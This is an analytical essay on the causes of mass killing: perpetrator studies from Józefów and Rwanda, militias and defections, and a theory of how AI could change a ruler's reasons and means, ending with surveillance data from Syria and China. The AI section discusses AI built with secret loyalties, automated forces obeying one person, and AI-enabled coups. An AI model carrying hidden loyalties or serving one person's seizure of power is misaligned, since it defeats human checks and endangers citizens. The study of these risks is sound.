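Sri Lanka shows how hard it is to separate an army's strength from its opponent's weakness. Valentino coded the case as a loss of strength by the rebels, but that loss also made the army relatively stronger. Chae calculates that the Sri Lankan government invested about $151,000 in each soldier in 2009, compared with $2,000 in Somalia. He cites a US State Department report that shelling near a "no fire zone" on 9 and 10 May killed or wounded 430 Tamil civilians, whom the government had allegedly urged to gather there.

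The trigger study suggests that weapons alone have rarely been enough to set off mass killing. Almost every government on its list had just come to power or faced a new challenge. Better weapons probably matter more for how a ruler responds to such a challenge, which would fit Chae's finding that stronger armies are associated with more killing of civilians in dictatorships and less in democracies.

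Mass killings have not required advanced weapons. A Rwandan government study of the 1994 genocide, whose accuracy nobody can verify, attributed 38% of the deaths to machetes, 17% to clubs and 15% to firearms. A campaign fought with such weapons depends on many people willing to use them.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The best-known study of how such people behave is the historian Christopher Browning's account of a German police unit in occupied Poland, which he based largely on the men's postwar testimony. On 13 July 1942, the unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, shot about 1,500 Jews in a forest near the village of Józefów, most of them women, children and elderly people, according to the educational website About Holocaust. The men were mostly middle-aged, working-class conscripts from Hamburg. Few had seen combat, and they had not been specially selected for this work.

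Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he passed on the order and offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. When the first man accepted, Trapp protected him from his angry captain. Even so, Browning (2024) estimates in *Ordinary Men* that 80% to 90% of the nearly 500 men became killers.

Fear of punishment cannot explain this. At postwar trials, defendants regularly claimed that disobedience would have meant a concentration camp or execution. Browning writes that in 45 years and hundreds of trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a single case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to such a penalty. Some men in other units may have believed they had no choice, but Trapp's men knew otherwise. Their officers asked for volunteers or picked men they knew were willing for small shootings, and did not force men who refused to kill to take part in large ones.

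Browning gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the order whether or not each man took part, so anyone who stepped aside left the killing to his comrades and risked being shunned by the only people he could turn to in a hostile country. Most who refused said they were too weak to kill, which left unchallenged the majority's belief that killing showed toughness. Claiming to be too good for it would have insulted everyone else.

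Career interests mattered too. Lieutenant Buchmann and another man who refused explained that they had civilian careers to return to and did not need promotion in the police. Propaganda had less direct influence. A decade of antisemitic propaganda had made it easier for the men to exclude Jews from moral concern, but the surviving training pamphlets were dull, and the most thorough appeared in 1943, after most of the Jews in the battalion's area were dead.

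Direct contact with the victims made the men less willing to kill, as it made volunteers less willing to obey in the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments. Later operations often spared the policemen that contact. The men surrounded towns and forced people onto trains, while specialists did the largest shootings or the killing took place in distant camps. Browning found that the men then felt almost no responsibility. Some still disobeyed when nobody was watching. They let people hide or escape, and a few deliberately missed when they fired.

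None of this stopped the killing at Józefów. If 100 of 500 men had refused from the start, the other 400 would have had to kill an average of 3.75 people each instead of three.

### Rwanda's 200,000 perpetrators

In Rwanda the government relied far more on civilians. The genocide of the Tutsi minority began immediately after the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana on 6 April 1994, and at least 500,000 people died in about 100 days. Estimates of the number of killers have ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would have included every Hutu adult in the country.

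Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, made a better estimate by interviewing 210 prisoners in 15 prisons who had confessed and been sentenced. He asked how many people had joined their attack and how many localities they came from. On average, 22 people took part from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government. Group membership changed from day to day, so he raised the figure to 30 to 35 for the whole genocide. He multiplied this by the 5,852 cellules where he thought killing had taken place, added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, and made a small reduction for areas with few Tutsi or an early rebel victory. This gave 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of active Hutu men aged 18 to 54.

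Court records support the estimate. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched files from about 1.6 million trials in the community courts that the government set up after the genocide. They estimate that the courts convicted about 229,000 to 234,000 people of violent crimes. Other researchers' estimates are as high as 600,000.

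How much the killing depended on this mass participation is less certain. The prisoners in Straus's sample admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. As an illustration, he assumed that 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, causing 126,000 deaths. The remaining 20,000 perpetrators, made up of soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians, would then have killed about 374,000 people, or 75% of the victims, at nearly 19 each. But if the prisoners had killed twice as many people as they admitted, ordinary participants would have accounted for about half the deaths.

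The court records show violence spread more widely, with 11% of violent offenders responsible for 25% of the violent crimes. But these figures count crimes rather than deaths, and one soldier could kill dozens. Human Rights Watch described soldiers who fired machine guns or grenade launchers into crowds, while elsewhere whole groups with clubs or sharpened bamboo killed a single person. So Straus's general point that a small armed minority did most of the killing is plausible, even if his percentages are only illustrative.

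Ordinary participants could still be essential without killing many people themselves. They searched houses, fields and marshes in groups and staffed roadblocks, and only one man in Straus's sample said he had attacked alone. They also had more reason to be afraid than the men in Trapp's battalion did, because the attackers killed some Hutu for refusing to take part.

More people took part in property crime than in killing. The courts found at least 618,000 people guilty of property crimes alone. Only about a fifth of those guilty of violence were also guilty of a property crime, so loot was probably not the main motive for most of the killers, unless the courts often ignored thefts by people they were already convicting of violence.

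Most Hutu men did not join an attack, but many of them were probably never asked, so the number who stayed out does not measure how many refused. Refusal almost never kept an area safe. By Straus's count, genocide took place in 133 of the 134 communes (districts) under government control, all except Giti.

### Militias as a warning sign

Rulers who doubt that their soldiers will kill civilians can use militias instead. In *Means to an end*, the political scientist Ore Koren (2017) tested whether the presence of pro-government militias helps to predict mass killing, using 270 episodes between 1981 and 2007 in which a government faced an internal threat. Adding information on militias to models of state-led mass killing significantly improved their predictions. The improvement held when he used estimates from those years to predict mass killing between 2008 and 2013.

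His explanation is that militias make mass killing easier for a regime. They free the regular army to fight armed opponents. Local recruits often support themselves and know the area, which helps them identify enemy sympathisers. The militias' ties to the government are hard to prove, which delays the domestic and foreign reaction. In most cases the militias, or groups they grew out of, existed before the killing. In Rwanda, the UN commander Roméo Dallaire warned before the genocide that the government was arming and training the Interahamwe militia.

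Militias may still be a symptom of a government's intentions, because a ruler who plans to kill has a reason to create them. Koren says in *Tipping the Balance* that militias can hardly be the main cause of organised state violence, but they help forecasters because they are easier to observe than intentions.

The mere presence of pro-government militias is less informative in a country already at war. In Chae's data on civil conflicts, a pro-government militia was active in 86% of the observations. His simplest model linked militias to a higher chance that the government would kill civilians, but the estimate fell by half and lost statistical significance once the model let the effect of military capacity differ between autocracies and democracies. Chae's data include much smaller killings than Koren's, so his result does not refute Koren's. Koren's finding is most useful where a government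 faces a threat that has not yet become a civil war.

### When soldiers and police refuse

Refusal has more effect when it threatens the ruler's hold on power. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth 2018) covers 308 campaigns between 1955 and 2013 to overthrow a government, secede or expel a foreign power. Governments committed mass killing during 92 of the 135 violent campaigns (68%) and 40 of the 173 mainly nonviolent ones (23%).

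Among nonviolent movements, defections from the armed forces reduced the odds of mass killing by as much as 88%, which would lower a campaign's risk from 23% to about 3.5%. Perkoski and Chenoweth argue that this is because soldiers find it harder to shoot unarmed fellow citizens, and a ruler who expects them to disobey may never order them to shoot.

In October 2000, several hundred thousand people gathered in Belgrade after Slobodan Milošević refused to accept defeat in an election. His government had a long record of killing civilians, but police and soldiers ignored orders to fire. Many explained that the protesters were their fellow citizens and posed little threat. The student movement Otpor had planned for this by spending years trying to win over the security forces.

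The 88% probably overstates the effect of defection alone. Soldiers have more reason to desert a government that already looks likely to fall, and such a government may be less able to organise a mass killing whatever its soldiers do. Protesters may also stay peaceful more often where they expect restraint. Syrian protesters met no such restraint in 2011. Perkoski and Chenoweth report 2,019 deaths between March and August, while the uprising was still mainly nonviolent.

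Rulers can also reduce the risk of defection in advance. Perkoski and Chenoweth found that military and single-party regimes were more likely than others to commit mass killing, perhaps because their forces are more cohesive. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* reports that security forces under a dictator's personal control are more likely to repress protests, and that mass uprisings are less likely to break out against such dictators.

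### Which steps needed many people

The number of people needed varied enormously from one part of a killing to another.

| Operation | People taking part | Victims | Victims per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a train from Vienna to the Sobibor killing centre, June 1942 | 16 | about 1,000 | about 60 |
| Rounding up and shooting the Jews of Józefów, July 1942 | nearly 500 | about 1,500 | about 3 |
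| Genocide in Rwanda, April to July 1994 | about 200,000 | at least 500,000 | at least 2.5 |

The figure for the train comes from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Order Police* and covers only the guards on a three-day journey. The museum records that German policemen guarded more than 700 such transports. Other people had to find those to be deported, run the railway and operate the camp. But most of those jobs were far removed from the killing, and clerks could compile lists or schedule trains without meeting a victim.

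Finding people, rounding them up and killing them at close range took the most people and exposed them most directly to the victims, so these steps gave the most people a chance to refuse. Each refusal had little effect when others could take over. At Józefów, as many as a fifth of the men avoided killing, but this did not save the village. Men who let people escape during later round-ups saved individuals but did not stop the operations.

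Refusal to take part has seldom ended a mass killing already under way. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* concludes that before the 1990s most atrocities ended when the perpetrators had achieved their goals by overwhelming force. Since then, endings have varied more. In Rwanda, the Tutsi-led rebel army stopped the genocide by winning the war.

These cases understate the importance of refusal because historians chose them for the killing that took place. A massacre that soldiers prevented would be missing from Valentino's list of 32 and from the histories of Józefów and Rwanda. Perkoski and Chenoweth's data do include uprisings that ended without a mass killing, but they contain little trace of a ruler's unspoken fear of mutiny. The share of mass killings that refusal has prevented is therefore unknown. Serbia shows that refusal can prevent a mass killing when whole units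 disobey together before the shooting starts, and the lower odds of mass killing that accompany defection suggest that Serbia was not the only case.

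## Theory: how AI could change a ruler's reasons and means for mass killing

Mass killing is rare partly because it is hard to organise and dangerous to attempt. A ruler needs people willing to do it, loses the work and taxes of those who die, and may provoke a revolt or foreign punishment. AI could change each of these factors. Few researchers who write about AI and political power discuss mass killing directly, but they do discuss conditions that atrocity forecasters already study, such as executive constraints, coups and threats from an opposition.

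### Dependence on soldiers and officials

Every dictator today depends on people who can disobey, resign or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could end that dependence. Developers could build machines that obey one person, which the paper calls singular loyalty. They could also give a system a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of an AI company. Or a few officials and executives could keep the best systems for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

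Very small groups have sometimes seized power. In Gabon, 150 soldiers briefly overthrew the president in 1964, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Coups of this kind succeed when the rest of the army stays out. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a plotter might need to control only part of an automated army.

Mass killing usually takes more people than a coup, but automation would let a campaign withstand more refusals. If an operation needs 400 of a commander's 500 men, it fails if more than 100 (20%) refuse. If machines cut the number needed to 100, it would fail only if more than 400 (80%) refused. The operation at Józefów went ahead even though up to a fifth of the men avoided killing. With enough machines, a campaign might continue despite mass disobedience like that of the Serbian police in 2000.

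Automation could also make refusal more reliable. Human refusals tend to be scattered, so other people carry out the orders. If developers trained a weapon to reject orders to attack civilians, every copy would reject them. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous military systems to work this way, but they expect armies to resist. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to its human operators, and commanders may not trust a weapon that can refuse orders. A leader could also use an AI adviser to search for legal arguments that would get the weapons to comply. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but gives them no rule for when the two conflict.

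*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that autonomous AI will leave authoritarian states less secure. Such states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate, and an autonomous system might break the law or act against the regime. These concerns give a dictator good reason to keep some human soldiers. But a weapon doesn't need to feel loyalty to follow orders, and one that behaves unpredictably also endangers civilians.

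Machines still need operators, maintenance, electricity and spare parts, so a ruler would still depend on other people. Most of them, though, would be technicians far from the victims, much like the clerks and railwaymen of earlier campaigns, and distance makes refusal less likely. But a few technicians who do refuse may disrupt the killing more than a few riflemen would. If only 50 people can keep a drone fleet flying and nobody can replace them, a walkout by 30 may ground it.

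A ruler depends on officials as well as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because people staff every part of them. Police officers can ignore an order, and judges and clerks use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems did this work, elections and courts might continue to exist but lose much of their influence over what the state does. A president could also order government AI systems to put his instructions first, as in one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Both changes would weaken constraints on the executive, and weak constraints are among the better-supported predictors of mass killing, so this is a fairly direct way AI could raise the risk.

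Whether automation raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on who writes the machines' rules and whether one person can change them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Their argument is about AI far more advanced than any that existed when they wrote, including robots that could completely replace soldiers. An army that uses AI only to analyse intelligence still needs people to do the killing.

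### Dependence on citizens' work and taxes

Governments also depend on the people they govern for money. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI that replaces workers to affect governments as oil affects a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource. A state that taxes its workers profits from schools, courts and roads that make them more productive, but a state that lives on oil does not need to care about most of its people. Drago and Laine suggest tracking this change by comparing the share of revenue that governments get from taxes on AI companies with the share that oil states get from oil. Corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The closer taxes on AI companies come to supplying shares like those of oil, the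 less governments depend on workers.

Neither *The Intelligence Curse* nor *Gradual Disempowerment* shows that a government with no need for its people would kill them. *Strategic Mass Killings*, by the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), links the two with a model. It predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, labour is unproductive, society is polarised and institutions constrain how groups share the money. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups support the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds.

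In an invented example, a country of ten million people must share $10 billion a year in resource income equally, so a minority of two million receives $2 billion. If each member of the minority pays $1,500 a year in taxes, the group contributes $3 billion, and everyone else would be $1 billion a year poorer without it. If AI took over their work and their taxes fell to $500 each, the group would contribute $1 billion and still receive $2 billion, which would give a ruthless government a financial motive to get rid of them.

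The motive depends on the rule that the money must be shared. A dictator who can keep all $10 billion doesn't need to kill anyone to avoid sharing it, and can neglect the minority or drive it out instead. Neglect can also be deadly, but it would count as mass killing only if it were deliberate and aimed at the group.

The record of oil states is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrats had ruled them since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to spend on welfare. Norway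 avoided the problem because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect most plots and use drones against an armed uprising. A ruler who had bought off his people could also go back to repression. Their argument is plausible if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, but that shift would probably show up in tax receipts years before it affected the risk of killing.

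The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe leave out too much conflict. They include feedback that weakens people but not feedback that strengthens them, such as strikes, new parties or laws against automation. People who expect to lose their influence may fight to keep it while they still have some. This makes permanent powerlessness less likely, but it could make mass killing more likely in the short run, because the most common trigger for mass killing is a serious challenge to a ruler.

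### Information about opponents

Phones and software help activists organise, but they also help the police watch them. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses a formal model to work out which side gains when technology helps both.

In the model, an authoritarian government and an opposition group choose how much effort to make, and neither sees the other's choice first. The government chooses a level of preventive repression, r, such as surveillance and censorship. The opposition chooses a level of effort, p, to put into strikes, protests or riots. S(r) is the probability that the government stops the opposition before it can organise. If that fails, G(p) is the probability that the opposition brings the government down. Both probabilities rise with effort, so:

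chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

The government receives 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, less the cost of repression. The opposition receives the reverse, less the cost of organising:

government's payoff = 1 − [1 − S(r)] × G(p) − C₁(r, t)

opposition's payoff = [1 − S(r)] × G(p) − C₂(p, t)

The letter t is the level of technology. A higher t makes each extra bit of effort cheaper for both sides.

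The government does best to repress more when it expects a more active opposition. The opposition does best to do less when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. There is exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

A rise in t always increases preventive repression. It makes repression easier, and it also makes organising easier, so the government expects a more active opposition and represses even more. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, because easier organising encourages it and heavier repression discourages it.

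Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The government's best choice is then r = t × p and the opposition's is p = t × (1 − r), which together give r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²).

| Level of technology (t) | Opposition's effort (p) | Chance that the government stops the opposition early | Chance that the opposition organises | Chance that the government falls |
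|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 6% | 94% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 80% | 20% | 8% |

Technology at first makes the government more likely to fall, but beyond t = 0.58 it makes the government safer. This turning point comes from the formulas chosen for the example, and t has no real-world units, so nobody can use the model to tell which side of it a particular country is on.

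Dragu and Lupu's model also applies when a government's rivals and victims have AI too. In a version where technology helps only the opposition, the government still represses more, because it expects more trouble. In a later article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), they add that governments may be slower than activists to learn a new tool but can then put far more money behind it. Wide access to AI is probably a better defence against a coup by a small group than against government repression, because, as Davidson and colleagues argue, many actors with similar tools can hold each other back.

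The model gives less cause for concern about mass killing than about human rights in general. Dragu and Lupu note that the worst atrocities tend to happen after an opposition has mobilised, while preventive repression usually takes less violent forms. They suggest that better surveillance could mean fewer massacres because there would be fewer protests to put down. In the example, raising t from 0.5 to 1 cuts the chance that an opposition organises from 80% to 50%. Mass killing would then become less common unless governments became at least 1.6 times as likely to kill once an opposition had organised.

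How much the risk falls also depends on which movements surveillance stops. Among the 308 campaigns that Perkoski and Chenoweth studied, governments committed mass killing during 23% of the nonviolent ones and 68% of the violent ones. If surveillance had stopped half of the nonviolent campaigns and none of the violent ones, perhaps because large open movements are easier to watch than small armed cells, there would have been 28% fewer campaigns but only 15% fewer mass killings. If a third of the stopped movements had later taken up arms and faced mass killing at the same rate as the other violent campaigns, that reduction in mass killings would have disappeared.

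Better information might also prevent some misjudgments. People who fear a dictator hide what they think, so he can easily misjudge how strong his opponents are. Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile for 15 years, held a referendum in 1988 because he was confident of winning, and lost. Accurate information could calm a ruler who overestimates his opponents, but it could also alarm one who had not noticed them. Most of the mass killings in Valentino's trigger study followed a new threat or a new leader, so software that detects threats earlier, or gives false warnings, could lead a ruler to decide to kill sooner.

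Dragu and Lupu's model cannot settle this because it treats all preventive repression as one quantity, r, so arresting 1,000 people and killing them both count as high values of r.

### Killing as a last resort

Valentino's influential *Final Solutions* describes mass killing as a strategy that small groups of leaders choose to counter threats and solve their most difficult problems. In his account, rulers usually prefer arrests to mass killing, and generally turn to killing after other methods have failed. The theory concerns the largest campaigns, since the book counts only those that killed at least 50,000 people within five years.

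Guerrilla war is the clearest case for this theory. As Valentino and colleagues argued, governments attack civilians when they cannot defeat the guerrillas who depend on them. A government that could tell which villagers were supplying the guerrillas could arrest those people and leave the rest alone. It would have good reason to, because indiscriminate violence usually fails in the long run, according to a 2014 review by Valentino summarised in The Journalist's Resource's *Why we kill*. The review cites the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's finding that such violence tends to backfire. One exception is Britain's campaign in the Second Anglo-Boer War of 1899 to 1902, which Downes studied in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* as a case in which indiscriminate violence helped to defeat an insurgency.

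The evidence is mixed on whether weaker states commit more mass killing. The 2010 draft of *Strategic Mass Killings* predicted more mass killing where state capacity is low, and Hazlett found lower risk in countries that produced more iron and steel. But Chae found that greater military capacity was associated with more killing of civilians in dictatorships, which is hard to explain if governments kill only because they are weak. Greater capacity may reduce a government's need to kill civilians, but it also leaves less to stop an unconstrained government from doing so.

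Software that identifies enemies also makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the million people in a region help the rebels, and a system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 helpers and 49,500 other people. If the government detains all 58,500 and later releases most of them, the system may have replaced a massacre with a mass arrest. If the government kills them, the deaths far exceed the 1,000 threshold for a mass killing, and about 85% of the victims never helped the rebels.

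The theory is weakest where a regime wants to destroy a whole group. The Wilson Quarterly's review of *Final Solutions* objected that Jews threatened Germany only in Hitler's imagination, that the Ottoman government used deportation into the Syrian desert as a way of killing Armenians, and that Hutu extremists let no Tutsi leave Rwanda in 1994. In such a campaign, better surveillance would help the killers find people who were hiding or had false papers, rather than lead them to make arrests instead of killing. The effect of surveillance on killing therefore depends largely on whether a government is looking for particular opponents or for everyone with a certain identity, and a government can move from one aim to the other using the same database.

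### Coups and rapid change

Even without military robots, AI could make politics less stable. Davidson and colleagues list possible causes, including job losses, sharper competition between countries, and new disputes such as whether AI systems should have rights. Earlier research has linked political instability to coups, which succeeded more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become less common since, but elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power are a growing concern. AI could also help these leaders find legal loopholes and enforce laws selectively against their opponents.

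The expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. For example, an officer corps that expects machines to replace it within five years has a reason to act before then.

In the longer run, a ruler with enough AI might face fewer coups, because machines do not form factions and surveillance can detect plotters among the officers. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the reasons rulers would want AI in government. Hacking could reverse this advantage, since an attacker who found a weakness shared by many military systems might be able to disable or take over all of them at once. The danger is probably greatest during the transition, when a government has automated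 enough to frighten its generals but still depends on them.

More coups would raise the risk of mass killing, but by a smaller percentage than the increase in coups. In Valentino's data, half of the onsets came within a year after a coup attempt or first major rebel attack. If these events cause onsets and became 50% more common, a high-risk country with a 5% chance of an onset each year would see that chance rise to about 6%. The increase is small because the other half of the onsets had no such event in the year before.

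### Trade ties and outside pressure

If trade ties restrain leaders, as Harff suggested, AI could strengthen that restraint for countries that have to import it. Drago and Laine expect a few laboratories, chip manufacturers and their home governments to control the technology, and a supplier could cut off a customer that was killing its own people. But the supplier would have to be willing, and Dragu and Lupu cite research that China and Russia already export digital control technology to other authoritarian governments. A supplier also has little leverage over software that the customer already runs on its own computers.

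AI could make the countries that produce it less vulnerable to sanctions if their machines made most of what they now buy abroad. Such a country might also sell AI services to the rest of the world. Its trade would then be large, like an oil exporter's, even though its government depended less on its citizens. A forecasting model that treats trade openness as a sign of lower risk would therefore underestimate the risk of mass killing there.

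Outside pressure is weakening for reasons that have little to do with AI. Cordell and Dukalskis (2025), in *Authoritarianism, Global Politics, and the Future of Human Rights*, attribute this to the growing number and strength of authoritarian states and the retreat of the United States from leadership on human rights. Even without that trend, the argument linking AI to trade would be the most speculative of these, because Harff's finding on trade is disputed.

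### Propaganda and exclusionary ideology

AI can cheaply produce propaganda in any language and tailor it to each reader. The study of radio reception in Rwanda is good evidence that propaganda can contribute to killing. According to Valentino's 2014 review, politicians have often used violence and fear of another ethnic group to win support from their own. AI could make this easier.

Mass killing may not depend much on persuasion, however. Valentino concluded in *Final Solutions* that small groups of leaders usually start it, often without active support from the wider public, and Browning found that training pamphlets had little direct influence on the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101. Propaganda can also replace violence, since a dictator has fewer reasons to kill people who believe him. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), reviewing research on authoritarian rule, describes the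 manipulation of information as a less demanding alternative to outright repression. Heavy-handed messages may even cause what Jedlička calls reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an ideology could become far more destructive, with hardly any human believers, if AI systems could spread it and carry out its demands. Ideologies have always needed enough living supporters to keep them going, which limited how much harm they could do. This argument depends on AI also replacing soldiers and officials, because a hateful ideology with few followers and no army would pose little threat.

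Harff's model measures the ideology of the ruling elite, and it is unclear why AI would change that ideology. By making propaganda easier to produce, AI could help an extremist party win power, which would raise a country's estimated risk, but it could equally help the party's rivals. It is likely to give extremists an advantage mainly where they control the channels that most people use.

### Past advances in weapons

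Valentino's 2014 review reports a dramatic fall in violence against civilians over the previous two decades, and Hazlett found a falling risk of genocide during political crises. These declines came as armies improved, which is evidence that better weapons don't make mass killing more common. The historian Alex Roland offers an explanation in *War and Technology*, which Jedlička cites. He argues that a new technology makes an action possible, but people decide whether to take it.

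This is a strong argument against expecting a jump in mass killing whenever a government buys better drones. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because earlier weapons let one soldier kill more people but still needed a soldier. The decline may also have had causes that outweighed the effect of better weapons, and Dragu and Lupu suggest that governments' growing ability to prevent protest could explain part of it. The number of ongoing mass killings has since risen, and the Early Warning Project recorded a twenty-year high for 2023. Campaigns could also become deadlier even if the number of onsets stays steady.

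The table below combines the arguments. Its strength ratings are judgments based on how well each predictor is established and how directly AI would affect it.

| Predictor | Likely direction of AI's effect on risk | What decides it | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on soldiers and officials | Up | Whether machines refuse unlawful orders, and whether one person controls them | Strong for largely automated forces, weak for AI that only assists people |
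| Dependence on citizens' work and taxes | Up, over decades | Whether institutions were strong before the money arrived, and whether revolt is still possible | Moderate |
| Information about opponents | Fewer uprisings, with a smaller and uncertain fall in mass killing | Whether suppressed movements turn to violence | Moderate for uprisings, weak for mass killing |
| Inability to tell guerrillas from civilians | Down where governments want particular opponents, up where they want a whole group | The government's aim, and the accuracy of the system | Moderate |
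| Coups and instability | Up during the transition, possibly down afterwards | How fast armies automate, and how secure their systems are | Moderate, but the effect is probably small |
| Trade ties and outside pressure | Unclear | Who supplies the AI, and whether they object to killing | Weak |
| Propaganda and exclusionary ideology | Slightly up | Who controls the channels, and whether the ideology still needs human followers | Weak to moderate |

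## Country and local data on digital surveillance and state violence

Dragu and Lupu's formal model leaves open whether a government that can watch its opponents closely will arrest them instead of killing them, or do more of both. In the first case, places with more surveillance should have more arrests and fewer deaths, and in the second, both numbers should be higher. Researchers have looked for these patterns in Syria, in China and across groups of countries, mostly using data on technology older and simpler than the AI systems of 2026.

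### Internet access and killing in Syria

During Syria's civil war, the government could restrict internet access in one province and leave it on in another. Gohdes (2020) argued in *Repression Technology* that this involved a trade-off. Leaving the internet on lets a government read its opponents' messages and find particular people. Cutting it off makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government can no longer monitor them online.

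To test this, Gohdes trained a program to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the regime into targeted ones, in which the killers had picked out the victim, and untargeted ones. Targeted killings made up a larger share where people had better internet access. In slides on an early version of the work, Gohdes (2014) put that share at about one in four in provinces with full access, so most killings were untargeted even there.

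A larger share of targeted killings does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Suppose the army kills 100 people in a province without internet access, ten of them targeted. With access, the targeted share would rise to 25% if the army killed 60 fewer people indiscriminately, for a total of 40 deaths. It would also rise to 25% if the army killed 20 more people it had identified online, for a total of 120.

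Gohdes also found much more state violence during shutdowns. The government timed its large shutdowns to coincide with military offensives, according to a summary of her later book in CPH Tech Policy Brief. The finding therefore does not show that keeping the internet on saves lives. An army that is about to bombard a town has a reason to cut the town's connections first, and restoring them would not stop the bombardment. Internet access also mattered less where the regime had informers and soldiers on the ground, so the internet partly substituted for older ways of finding people.

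Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, said that American hackers accidentally caused the nationwide outage of late 2012. Gohdes told EFF, a digital rights group, that her results on outages and daily killings did not seem to depend on that case. Many accidental outages would let a researcher separate the effect of an outage from the government's plans, but one is not enough.

All of these comparisons come from within a mass killing already under way. They help explain how a government chose its victims after it decided to kill, but not why it decided to.

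### Arrests and protest in China

China built its police surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in stages. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, used this timing to compare changes in repression between places that had the system and places that did not yet have it. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels and stations and to internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures (groups of counties) had finished it by 2005, and about 280 had not. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts then rose 11.6% more in the early group. A second method, which accounts for the previous year's spending, gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

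The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. The number of recorded political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county per year, nearly doubling from an average of 0.13. This is fairly good evidence that the cameras caused arrests, because the ministry spread the pilot counties across the country and past political arrests did not predict which ones it chose. The increase is small in absolute terms, about 63 prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, but the counts come from human rights groups' lists, which probably miss many detentions. By 2017 the gap between pilot and other counties had closed, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

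Xu also found that welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-stage system. The shortfall in welfare, education and farming together was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so local governments were not simply moving money from one budget to the other. Xu argues that a government that cannot tell its determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens buys off the second group with public services. Once it can identify the determined opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. In these data, arrests therefore took the place of welfare, not of killing.

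Xu suggests that early arrests reduce the need for violent crackdowns later, but does not test this. The spending figures leave out the army and the People's Armed Police, the forces most likely to carry out a large massacre. Xu's theory also applies mainly to stable dictatorships without large resource incomes, whereas mass killing usually begins during war or political crisis.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most direct study of AI, covers protest rather than arrests. It matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest, so simply comparing purchases with unrest would have made AI look like a cause of protest.

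Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local weather affects whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture, and police cannot control the weather. Where police had already bought more facial recognition, weather favourable to unrest led to less of it than in other prefectures. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, though the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about a half. When they measured purchases of AI and cameras together, a one-standard-deviation increase cut the effect by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks.

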